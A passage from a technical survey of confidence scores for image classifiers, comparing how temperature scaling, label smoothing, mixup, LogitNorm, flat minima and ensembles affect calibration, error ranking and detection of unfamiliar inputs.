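A wrong answer at 0.999 adds 6.9 to the log loss sum, compared with 2.3 for a wrong answer at 0.9. Softening the few extreme confidences therefore lowers log loss more than keeping the other 90% calibrated, and ECE quadruples. Galil and colleagues found some networks whose ECE got worse after temperature scaling, which they attribute to this mismatch between log loss and ECE. Most networks improved, and the worst calibrated ones became nearly as well calibrated as the average.

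### Does temperature scaling improve ranking?

Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, for better or worse. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, it usually raised error AUROC, enough that they list the effect among their main findings. Error AUROC mostly rose for networks with a fitted temperature below 1, which were underconfident, and tended to fall for those with a temperature above 1.

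Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. They trained three networks on CIFAR-100 (a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50) and averaged the results over five random seeds. The comparison is fair because accuracy, which normally affects excess AURC along with ranking, is constant here.

Three differences between the studies could account for most of the disagreement:

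- Rabanser and Papernot trained their networks in the standard way, which on CIFAR-100 usually produces overconfidence. If so, their temperatures were above 1, in the range where the larger survey found no gain either. They don't report the temperatures in their comparison, so this remains a guess.
- A small gain in error AUROC is hard to see in excess AURC. At 75% accuracy, excess AURC is 0.216 for a random ranking and 0 for a perfect one, so a gain of one percentage point in error AUROC is worth about 0.004 on average.
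- They partly disagree about how to describe the same results. Galil and colleagues call the gains great, while Rabanser and Papernot cite them as small improvements.

The number of classes may also matter. An underconfident ImageNet network can give each of 998 implausible classes a probability of 0.0003, which adds up to about 0.30. Softmax confidence then depends heavily on this total, which may have little to do with whether the prediction is right. A temperature below 1 shrinks the total and makes confidence depend more on the second most probable class, which is the most likely to be the true one if the prediction is wrong. A network with 100 classes has less of this scattered probability to remove.

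Even within one network, better calibration did not indicate better ranking. Galil and colleagues found that the networks whose error AUROC improved were not necessarily those whose ECE improved, and that the fitted temperature predicted only the change in error AUROC.

Other recalibration methods can make ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so all predictions in a bin become tied. In the calibration example, putting the six most confident of the ten predictions in one bin and the other four in a second lowers ECE from 0.086 to zero, but it also lowers error AUROC from 0.714 to 0.690. In a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues, which Rabanser and Papernot cite, histogram binning consistently lowered error AUROC, as did vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust each class's logit separately.

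### Repairing a score that ranks badly

Some accurate networks have a softmax confidence that ranks their errors poorly, as EfficientNet-V2-XL does. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose a repair that needs no retraining. It divides each input's logits by their overall size and takes the largest result as the score:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

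With $p=2$ the denominator is the Euclidean length of the logit vector, and the user can tune $p$ on held-out data. The division acts like a separate temperature for each input, so it can reorder predictions far more than one shared temperature can. In Cattelan and Silva's tests on ImageNet classifiers, dividing this way considerably improved abstention for networks with this fault. The logits therefore already contained the information needed for a better ranking, and the fault lay largely in the score.

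The repair could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because it discards the size of the logits. For the three photographs at the beginning, $p=2$ gives 0.90 for the clear dog, 0.73 for the half-hidden animal and 0.97 for the car. The two familiar photographs are in the right order, but the car now has the highest score. It ranked last by maximum logit because all its logits were low. These logits are invented, so the example shows only that such a loss is possible.

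### Temperature, ODIN and the maximum logit in detection

The OpenOOD benchmark includes temperature scaling among its detectors. For CIFAR-100, its published detection AUROCs, in percent, are:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Softmax confidence after temperature scaling | 80.90 | 78.74 |

The near inputs are photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by content, but for this network the far inputs were harder to detect with either score. Fitting the temperature takes only familiar images, so the small improvement in detection is a by-product of calibration. On the same dataset, temperature scaling removed over 90% of the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet. The networks differ, but the results suggest that removing nearly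 all of a network's calibration error may improve its detection by only about a point.

A temperature chosen separately for each input can improve detection more than a shared one, since it can depend on information that the logits don't contain. *ATS* (Krumpl, 2024) calculates this temperature from the features in the network's intermediate layers. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR@95 of all seven detectors tested, including softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy. A shared temperature can't improve detection by the maximum logit, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

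ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2018, also divides the logits by a temperature $T$. It shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises softmax confidence, then uses the softmax confidence of the altered image as the score. The shift is meant to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Galil and colleagues applied ODIN to their ImageNet classifiers with settings selected for the best average detection on seven of them. These settings were a temperature of 2 and a shift of only 0.00001, so most of the effect probably came from the temperature.

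Error AUROC mostly improved in networks with a fitted temperature below 1, but the temperature chosen for good detection was above 1. A high temperature gives every class about equal weight, so the score reflects how far the predicted class stands out from all the others rather than from the next most likely class. That may better indicate that an input belongs to a known class, even when two similar classes both score highly. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Galil and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each network for calibration but used a single temperature for all networks in ODIN.

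ODIN improved detection for most networks but made it worse for others. The same network could also gain at one level of difficulty and lose at another. For ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, the relative gain in detection AUROC was 0.4% on the easiest classes and 9% on the hardest. The maximum logit had even more uneven effects, harming most networks but considerably helping vision transformers. It improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%, the best result of any network and score in the study.

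Galil and colleagues built a separate set of difficulty levels for each score, because levels based on softmax confidence contain the classes that are hardest for softmax and would favour any other score. The classes at each level therefore differed partly between scores, and a small difference in detection at one level could come from the classes. The large gains for vision transformers are harder to explain this way. The network still mattered, since ViT-L/32-384 was the best detector with every score they tried.

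Galil and colleagues did not report error AUROC for ODIN or the maximum logit, so we can't tell from their results whether a gain in detection came with worse ranking. For two other scores, they measured or described both detection and ranking.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on after training and runs each input through the network many times. Each run gives somewhat different probabilities, and the score is the entropy of their average. Galil and colleagues used 30 runs and found that the method lowered error AUROC in all 11 networks they tested. Some of the results, in percent:

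| Network | Error AUROC, softmax confidence | Error AUROC, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 86.88 | 86.14 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 86.20 | 84.54 |
| VGG11 | 86.31 | 84.30 |
| VGG11 without batch normalization | 86.19 | 83.94 |
| VGG19 | 86.52 | 85.06 |

The average loss was 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy also changed, because averaging the runs can alter a prediction, but never by more than 0.22 points. In detection, however, Monte Carlo dropout improved on softmax confidence, especially for the easier classes. MobileNets, which lost ranking quality, were among the networks whose detection improved most.

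Monte Carlo dropout's gain in detection and loss in ranking may not come mainly from its random runs. Unlike the baseline, it averages many runs and uses entropy instead of the largest probability. Galil and colleagues tested these two changes separately for detection and found that entropy from a single ordinary run gave most of the gain, while the extra runs added a little. They didn't test them separately for ranking, so the loss could also come from entropy.

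An example shows how entropy could have both effects. One photograph gets a probability of 0.5 for each of two dog breeds. Another gets 0.6 for one class and 0.01 for each of 40 others. If the network is calibrated, the second prediction is more likely to be right, and softmax confidence ranks it higher. Low entropy means high confidence, so entropy ranks the second prediction lower (2.15 compared with 0.69), which is the wrong order for detecting errors. That order may still be better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a photograph with probability spread over 40 classes may be unlike anything in the training data, while one with probability split between two breeds almost certainly shows a dog.

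If a network has perfect full-distribution calibration, no other score computed from its probabilities can rank errors better than softmax confidence. This limit does not apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a different score can improve detection while making the ranking of errors worse.

### Raw similarity in CLIP

CLIP compares an image with each class name by the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The confidence score can be the highest similarity itself, or the highest value after applying softmax to all the similarities. The predicted class is the same either way.

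The table shows both scores for a CLIP classifier with three classes: husky, malamute (a similar sled dog) and zebra. The similarities are invented. The last column applies the softmax after multiplying them by 100, a typical scale for CLIP.

| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Zebra | Highest similarity | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled dog, clear | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.170 | 0.300 | 0.550 |
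| Zebra, blurred | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.995 |
| Car | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.909 |

Ranking by highest similarity correctly puts the car last, because the car matches none of the class names well. But it ranks the sled dog above the zebra, although the sled dog's label is little better than a coin toss and the zebra's is almost certainly right. Softmax ranks the two animals correctly but puts the car above the sled dog. As with logits, softmax keeps only the differences between the similarities, so it loses how well the image matches any class.

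Galil and colleagues found the same reversal in real CLIP models. Adding a layer trained on ImageNet labels had a similar effect to applying softmax, though it also changes the classifier. They give no figures for the error ranking, so the size of the reversal is unclear.

The advantage of raw similarity in detection was also limited to easier classes. At the hardest level, even CLIP's best version fell below the median network. Galil and colleagues suspect that the class names are the cause. An image of a viceroy butterfly matches the text "monarch butterfly" well partly because both names contain "butterfly", and the same could happen with butterflies that look different from a monarch.

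Results from CLIP and Monte Carlo dropout show that the better score for detecting errors is often the worse one for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even on the same network. Someone who measured only error AUROC would have chosen softmax confidence in both cases and got worse detection of unfamiliar inputs. This is consistent with the surveys, where networks with higher error AUROC tended to detect new classes better, because the surveys kept the score fixed and varied the network. Their correlation therefore doesn't help in choosing a score.

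### Scores computed from features

GRAM, a feature-based score, is one of the best detectors of unfamiliar inputs for the 56 ResNet-50s, but it can't rank errors at all. Its advantage over softmax confidence in detection comes from the images the network misclassifies. According to the averages published in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, replacing softmax confidence with GRAM raises detection AUROC from 85.0% to 89.7% for a network with 75% accuracy. Misclassified images become much easier to tell from unfamiliar ones, which adds 5.5 points, while correctly classified images become slightly harder to tell from them, which subtracts 0.75.

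So the whole gain comes from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. These should score high for detection, because they belong to known classes, but low for abstention. A single score could still be perfect for both tasks if it ranked right answers first, wrong answers second and unfamiliar inputs last. But a score can detect unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence does, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

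The opposite approach is to train a second model on the network's features to predict which answers are right. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this without changing the classifier's answers. Rabanser and Papernot recommend such scores over temperature scaling for deciding when to abstain, because features can distinguish inputs that have the same softmax confidence. However, the second model learns only from right and wrong answers on familiar inputs, so nothing in its training requires it to give unfamiliar inputs low scores.

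A confidence score can also use the order of the classes below the predicted one. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes ExCeL, an earlier post-hoc method that combines this order with the maximum logit. Suppose a network correctly labels 100 photographs as huskies, and malamute comes second in 80 of them. If it labels a new photograph a husky but puts zebra second, the photograph is suspect even if the maximum logit is high. Wrong answers might also break the usual order, in which case the same score could help both to detect unfamiliar inputs and to rank errors. The paper's comparison of 34 methods includes only detection results, so it doesn't show whether the better detectors also rank errors well.

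## Changing how the network is trained

Unlike applying a new score to a finished network, changing how the network is trained changes its answers and features, so it could improve calibration, ranking and detection together, or improve one and worsen another. The cleanest experiments change one part of training, keep the architecture and data the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds. This avoids most of the confounding in surveys of public networks, although accuracy usually changes too.

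### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing, which developers use to raise accuracy, mixes this label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. With a mixing share $\alpha$ of 0.1 and three classes, the label for a photograph of a dog becomes 0.933 for dog and 0.033 each for cat and horse. Predicting a class with certainty no longer minimizes the training loss, which counteracts overconfidence.

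In principle this shouldn't affect ranking. A network that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would report $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$ for a class whose true probability is $q$, which is a strictly increasing function of $q$. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain why real networks rank worse anyway. With ordinary log loss, each training step moves the logit of class $k$ in proportion to $q_k - p_k$, the true probability minus the predicted one. Label smoothing adds

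$$-\alpha\left(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to this step. It therefore pushes the predicted class's logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be right.

Suppose the network gives two photographs a probability of 0.9 for dog, but the first has a 95% chance of showing a dog and the second only 40%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing adds a push of −0.062 to the dog logit for the first photograph and −0.007 for the second. It therefore lowers the logit more when the prediction is probably right than when it is probably wrong. Unfamiliar inputs never appear in training, so label smoothing lowers their logits only through the features they share with familiar images.

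The argument covers single training steps, not the end result of training, so Xia and colleagues also examined fully trained networks. They grouped the predictions of an ImageNet ResNet-50 by softmax confidence and compared the maximum logits of right and wrong predictions within each group. These were about the same after ordinary training, but after label smoothing the wrong predictions had higher maximum logits, as the argument predicts.

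They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label each pixel of street scenes, varying only the amount of label smoothing, $\alpha$. Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage but raised it at low coverage, and more smoothing did more harm. With a target of 1% errors on ImageNet, the networks trained with label smoothing had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, the pixel classifiers trained with and without label smoothing both labelled part of the pavement as road, but only the one trained with it was very confident.

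Sketches made the damage worse. Xia and colleagues added 50,889 sketches of ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and let each network answer the 10% of images it was most confident about. The share of those answers that were wrong, in percent, follows from their counts:

| Label smoothing $\alpha$ | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
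| 0.2 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

For the ResNet-50, setting $\alpha = 0.3$ doubled the number of sketches among the accepted images and raised their error rate from 6.4% to 27.4%. The sketches show familiar classes under changed conditions, so this result is not evidence about new classes.

The logits of a smoothed network still contain the information needed for a better ranking. Cattelan and Silva proposed dividing the logits by their overall size. This brought the ranking in smoothed networks close to that in networks trained without smoothing, where the division made little difference. For example, the logits (4, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3) give the same softmax confidence, but after each set is divided by its Euclidean length, the largest values are 0.94 and 0.82. The division therefore lowers the score of predictions with unusually high logits, which are more often wrong in a smoothed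 network.

Label smoothing may explain why some accurate networks in the survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers are so bad at ranking their errors below their correct predictions. Xia and colleagues found that many of the poor performers had been trained with it. Label smoothing is so routine on ImageNet that some papers don't mention using it, including those that introduced the EfficientNets.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

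Label smoothing is one of several training methods that reduce overconfidence. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether such methods also help users find errors. They compared ordinary training with label smoothing and four other methods:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat.
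- Focal loss gives less weight to images whose true class already has a high probability. In its usual form it multiplies the log loss by $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.01 at $p = 0.9$, so the network gains little by becoming more confident still.
- CS-KD penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for different images of the same class.
- An L1 penalty adds the size of the logits to the loss.

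Zhu and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each. The methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. The ECE of a DenseNet fell from 2.96% to 1.39% with mixup and to 1.36% with focal loss.

The ranking of errors got worse. The table averages error AUROC, in percent, over the ResNet, the DenseNet and a WideResNet:

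| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 86.4 |
| Focal loss | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| L1 penalty | 89.9 | 84.8 |
| Mixup | 89.8 | 85.9 |
| CS-KD | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| Label smoothing | 83.9 | 85.0 |

Every method lowered error AUROC for all three networks on both datasets, though focal loss lowered it by less than 0.1 points for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Changes in accuracy don't explain these drops. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports that a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.91% with ordinary training and 95.92% with label smoothing. Its error AUROC fell from 93.1% to 83.6% with label smoothing, and its AURC rose from 0.005 to 0.017.

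A gain in accuracy can improve AURC even when confidence ranking gets worse. On CIFAR-100, mixup improved the WideResNet's AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505 by making the network more accurate, even though its error AUROC fell slightly.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that these methods lower confidence on all answers, including those that are easy and right. The confidence levels of right and wrong answers then overlap more, even as average confidence moves closer to accuracy. They support this by showing that mixup and label smoothing increase the calibration error computed on right answers alone. This evidence is weak, because even a perfectly calibrated network must be less than certain about some of its right answers, and the computation counts all of that uncertainty as error.

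Their decomposition of log loss is more informative. It splits the part of the loss that a better network could avoid into a calibration loss and a grouping loss. Grouping loss arises when answers given with the same confidence have different chances of being right. If a network reports 80% confidence in 100 answers, of which 50 have a 95% chance of being right and 50 have a 65% chance, the average chance is 80%, so the calibration loss is zero but the grouping loss is not. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced the calibration loss but increased the grouping loss.

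Temperature scaling was far less harmful than label smoothing. It lowered error AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points in six combinations of network and dataset, with the temperature fitted on held-out images. Galil and colleagues saw a similar decline for overconfident networks. Unlike a training method, temperature scaling can also be easily removed afterwards.

The same methods made ranking worse in ImageNet ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, so the problem is not limited to small images. The drop in ranking quality varies a lot, however, with label smoothing lowering error AUROC by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

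### The newer torchvision recipes

Torchvision offers two sets of weights for many of its ImageNet networks. The second set is more accurate because it was trained with a newer recipe, but it is worse at detecting new classes. Xiong, Xu and Yao investigated why in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, and found the pattern in both convolutional networks and transformers. Between versions, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.9%, while its detection AUROC with the maximum logit as the score fell from 83.0% to 72.8%.

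The newer recipe makes seven changes to the old one. Two alter only the images. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen change, such as a shift in brightness. Label smoothing and mixup alter the labels. The other three changes are longer training, a different weight decay, and a running average of the network's weights.

Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one of the seven changes at a time to the old recipe. Only label smoothing and mixup clearly harmed detection by maximum logit. Mixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% but lowered detection AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0%, and combining it with label smoothing harmed detection more than either did alone. These results are much stronger evidence of cause than the gap between the published weights, which differ in all seven.

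They trace the harm to the size of the maximum logit. Label smoothing and mixup both reduce it during training, but more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. If a familiar image has a maximum logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8, cutting both by 20% gives 8 and 6.4, which keeps their order. Cutting the familiar one by 40% and the unfamiliar one by 20% gives 6 and 6.4, which reverses it. Unequal reductions of this kind can't correct a wrong ordering, because a familiar image that already scored lower stays lower. Measurements on the trained networks fit this explanation. Label smoothing and mixup reduced the logits of familiar images by a larger percentage than those of unfamiliar images, while random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed the logits of either group.

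Training with mixup also brought the maximum logits of ordinary familiar images closer to those of blended images. An even blend of a cat and a horse belongs to neither class, and its maximum logit is hard to distinguish from that of an unfamiliar image. Mixup therefore probably brought the maximum logits of familiar images closer to those of unfamiliar images too.

If the damage is mostly in the logits, replacing the last layer should undo much of it. The first remedy, AugDelete, keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. On the ResNet-50 it had these effects, with all figures in percent:

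| | Old recipe | New recipe | New recipe with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| Detection AUROC, maximum logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| Detection AUROC, ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| Detection AUROC, nearest neighbour | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Detection AUROC, NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |

ASH trims the features before computing the logits, and NNGuide multiplies the negative energy, which is computed from the logits, by a measure of similarity to nearby training images. The scores that depend on logits lost between 10 and 30 points under the new recipe, while the nearest-neighbour score, which uses only features, hardly changed.

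AugDelete gave most of its benefit with a tenth of the training images and nearly all of it with 20% to 30%. It restored the AUROC of the maximum logit but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It only partly restored FPR@95 for the same score, which was 53% under the old training recipe, 85% under the new one and 63% after AugDelete. NNGuide's AUROC also stayed nine points below its level under the old recipe, so some of the damage must be in the features.

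The second remedy, AugRevise, trains a new network. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and adds a term that separates ordinary images from blends. If $\lambda$ is the share of one image in a blend, the added loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\sum_k e^{z_k^{\text{blend}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$$

For an even blend the right side is 0.5, so the negative energy of the ordinary image should be higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The formula therefore fixes a difference between energies, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as a fixed ratio between maximum logits.

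With the maximum logit as the score, AugRevise improved both accuracy and detection over the old recipe:

| Data | Accuracy, old recipe (%) | Accuracy, AugRevise (%) | Detection AUROC, old recipe (%) | Detection AUROC, AugRevise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 86.4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.8 |

Putting label smoothing back lowered detection AUROC on the 200 classes from 87.9% to 87.2%, and accuracy by 0.3 points. On the full ImageNet, AugRevise is still three points less accurate than the published network, which used the new recipe and trained for longer. The conflict between accuracy and detection is smaller than it appears from the published weights, but these results don't remove it.

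RegMixup, a variant that trains on the ordinary images alongside the blends, avoided most of mixup's harm. On the 200 classes it reached an accuracy of 87.6% with a detection AUROC of 87.0%, the same as without mixup. The effect of AugMix, which does not change the label, depended more on the data. It improved calibration and detection slightly in the survey of 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s. On CIFAR-100 its detection AUROC with softmax confidence was 78.3%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training (the average of the benchmark's near and far results), and its accuracy was also lower.

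### Training for detection

LogitNorm also restrains the logits, but its purpose is to improve detection. It divides the logits by the length of the logit vector before computing the loss, so the network can't lower the loss just by scaling them all up. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and showed that it reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

LogitNorm improves detection only slightly on the OpenOOD benchmark. With softmax confidence as the score, its detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 averages 80.0%, one point higher than with ordinary training, but accuracy falls by about a point. On ImageNet, its AUROC reaches 83.1%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 achieves with the maximum logit.

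Outlier exposure trains the network on images from other classes alongside its labelled images. The loss on these outliers is lowest when the network gives all its known classes the same probability. This directly lowers the network's confidence on the outliers, and is meant to lower it on other unfamiliar images too.

Zhu and colleagues found both methods effective for detection but harmful to the ranking of errors. Averaged over their three architectures, error AUROC changed as follows:

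| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 86.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| LogitNorm | 89.5 | 80.0 |

Both methods also lowered accuracy in all three architectures. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm's loss of 6.6 points is larger than that of any of the calibration methods. A user who chose it for its one-point gain in detection would therefore get much worse abstention.

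To explain the conflict, Zhu and colleagues picture two familiar classes as bell curves on a line. Errors occur mostly between the curves, where either class is plausible. Unfamiliar inputs may fall there too, or beyond the outer edges, where softmax confidence is high. Low softmax confidence identifies the errors and the unfamiliar inputs in the middle, so it works tolerably for both. Training a network to detect the remaining unfamiliar inputs means contrasting familiar with unfamiliar inputs, which tends to make right and wrong answers on familiar inputs harder to tell apart.

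Training with outliers doesn't have to worsen error ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenMix, a method that uses images from other classes to improve it. What the network learns from outliers seems to matter more than whether it sees any.

When all the training images come from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images, they share a visual style. Style then doesn't help to tell the classes apart, so training does little to make the network represent it. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on eight such datasets to also reproduce the part of a general-purpose network's features that doesn't distinguish the classes. This lowered FPR@95 on images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for three feature-based scores. Accuracy on familiar images stayed the same or rose slightly, so it would have given almost no sign of this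 large improvement in far detection.

The general-purpose network, used alone, had an FPR@95 of 1% for images from other domains but 81% for new classes within the same domain. Detection relied on information learned from the class labels for the new classes, and on information missing from those labels for images from other domains.

### Flat minima

Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss toward a minimum. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. A small change in the weights can flip a right answer that has only a small lead over the next class, so Zhu and colleagues suspected that flat minima would come with a larger gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

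They tested two ways of finding flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks, at each step, for the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, and then lowers the loss at that worst point. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several moments during one training run. Combining the two gave these averages over all four architectures:

| Data | Training | ECE (%) | Error AUROC (%) |
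|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 3.3 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM and SWA | 0.6 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 9.8 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM and SWA | 4.8 | 88.1 |

Calibration, confidence ranking and accuracy all improved for every architecture on both datasets, so better calibration does not have to come with worse ranking. Label smoothing lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers, while the combined method mostly lowered confidence in wrong answers.

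With flat minima, error AUROC also kept improving until the end of training. Under ordinary training, it peaked and then fell while test accuracy was still rising, so stopping early would have given better ranking but a less accurate classifier. Flat minima still helped on blurred and otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 images, raising error AUROC by 2.9 to 5.3 points over ordinary training.

In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues also report strong detection of unfamiliar inputs on standard benchmarks, which would make this one of the few methods that improve calibration, ranking and detection together. However, its gains in calibration and ranking were measured on small images. Xia and colleagues' results give an indirect hint about ImageNet. They trained their vision transformer with SAM, and label smoothing harmed it less than it harmed the ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in architecture,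 so SAM may not be the reason.

### Ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. If three networks label the car a cat, a dog and a horse, each giving 0.9 to its own label and 0.05 to each of the other two classes, the average is 0.33 for every class. On a clear photograph of a dog, the networks will usually agree, so the average for "dog" stays high. The ensemble lowers confidence on errors and unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that its members disagree about them, so confidence stays high if all three confidently label the car a horse.

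Xia and colleagues cite several earlier studies and describe deep ensembles as a reliable way to improve abstention, detection and the combination of the two. However, an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as long to run as a single network. SWA avoids this by averaging weights, which leaves only one network to run.

### Which measures move together

The table compares each method with ordinary training. It combines experiments on different networks and datasets because no single experiment measured all four quantities. "Mixed" means that the direction of the effect differed between networks or datasets, and "not measured" means that none of the experiments above included the comparison. The entries for CutMix and for the full torchvision recipe's ECE come from the survey of 56 ResNet-50s.

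| Change in training | Accuracy | ECE | Error AUROC | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | mixed | better | worse | worse |
| Mixup | better | mixed | worse | worse |
| RegMixup | better | not measured | not measured | mixed |
| CutMix | better | worse | not measured | worse |
| AugMix | mixed | better | not measured | mixed |
| Newer torchvision recipe | better | worse | not measured | worse |
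| AugRevise | better | not measured | not measured | better |
| Focal loss | mixed | better | worse | not measured |
| CS-KD | mixed | better | worse | not measured |
| L1 penalty on logits | mixed | better | worse | not measured |
| LogitNorm | mixed | not measured | worse | better |
| Outlier exposure | worse | not measured | worse | better |
| SAM and SWA | better | better | better | better |
| Deep ensembles | not measured | not measured | better | better |

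Error AUROC and the detection of unfamiliar inputs rise or fall together with label smoothing, mixup, flat minima and ensembles, but not with LogitNorm and outlier exposure, the two methods designed for detection. Error AUROC may therefore predict detection fairly well among networks not trained specifically for it, such as those in public model libraries, but be misleading when the comparison includes networks that were.

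Accuracy rises in several rows where detection gets worse, so it is a poor guide to detection. The ECE column is harder to interpret because the same method can raise or lower ECE. Mixup lowered it on CIFAR-10 but raised it sharply in the survey of ImageNet ResNet-50s. Mixup lowers confidence, which improves the calibration of a very overconfident CIFAR network but can make a nearly calibrated ImageNet network underconfident. The network trained with the newer torchvision recipe must be underconfident, because its ECE was 41.3% and overconfidence alone could account for at most 19.1% at its accuracy of 80.9%.

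This limits the survey's finding that a high ECE is a warning of poor detection. Mixup and label smoothing can raise ECE on ImageNet as they weaken detection, but they lower it on CIFAR, where the warning would probably be missing or misleading.

Label smoothing makes error ranking worse on both CIFAR and ImageNet in the two studies that checked. The sizes of effects are less consistent across datasets. AugRevise improved detection by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 but by 1.8 on ImageNet, and the published figures showing LogitNorm's large harm to ranking cover only CIFAR. Someone training a network on larger images can expect label smoothing to make abstention worse, but would have to measure how much worse on that network to know whether the gain in accuracy is worth it.

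## Benchmarks that mix errors with unfamiliar inputs

A user who wants to avoid wrong answers may not care whether an error came from a half-hidden dog or from an unfamiliar object such as a car, since the classifier should have abstained on both. The studies above mostly measured these two kinds of failure separately and then compared the results. Some researchers think it is more useful to include both in one test and measure how many failures the whole system lets through.

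In 2021, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz split ImageNet by visual similarity, using 266 classes for training and another 266 for testing detection. They reported accuracy, calibration and detection for eight training methods. Ensembles of ordinary networks were among the best on both the familiar classes and detection, as was MIMO, a single network that learns to process several images at once and averages its answers. Temperature scaling had a mild effect at best. They did not rank misclassified images from familiar classes together with unfamiliar images, so the results don't show how a system would handle both.

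### The case for one test

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that four separate fields claim to be solving the same problem. Work on ranking errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs, selective prediction and estimating uncertainty all promises to catch a classifier's failures, but each field has its own measures and baselines. They see three faults in this:

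- Methods rarely compete with their real rivals. ConfidNet and two similar methods for learning a confidence score had never been compared with each other.
- Most tests leave out most causes of failure. Researchers usually test error ranking on familiar data and detection on new classes, so few tests cover blur, a different camera or an unusual variety of a known class.
- Detection tests check whether the input is unfamiliar, when the stated purpose is to find out whether the answer is wrong.

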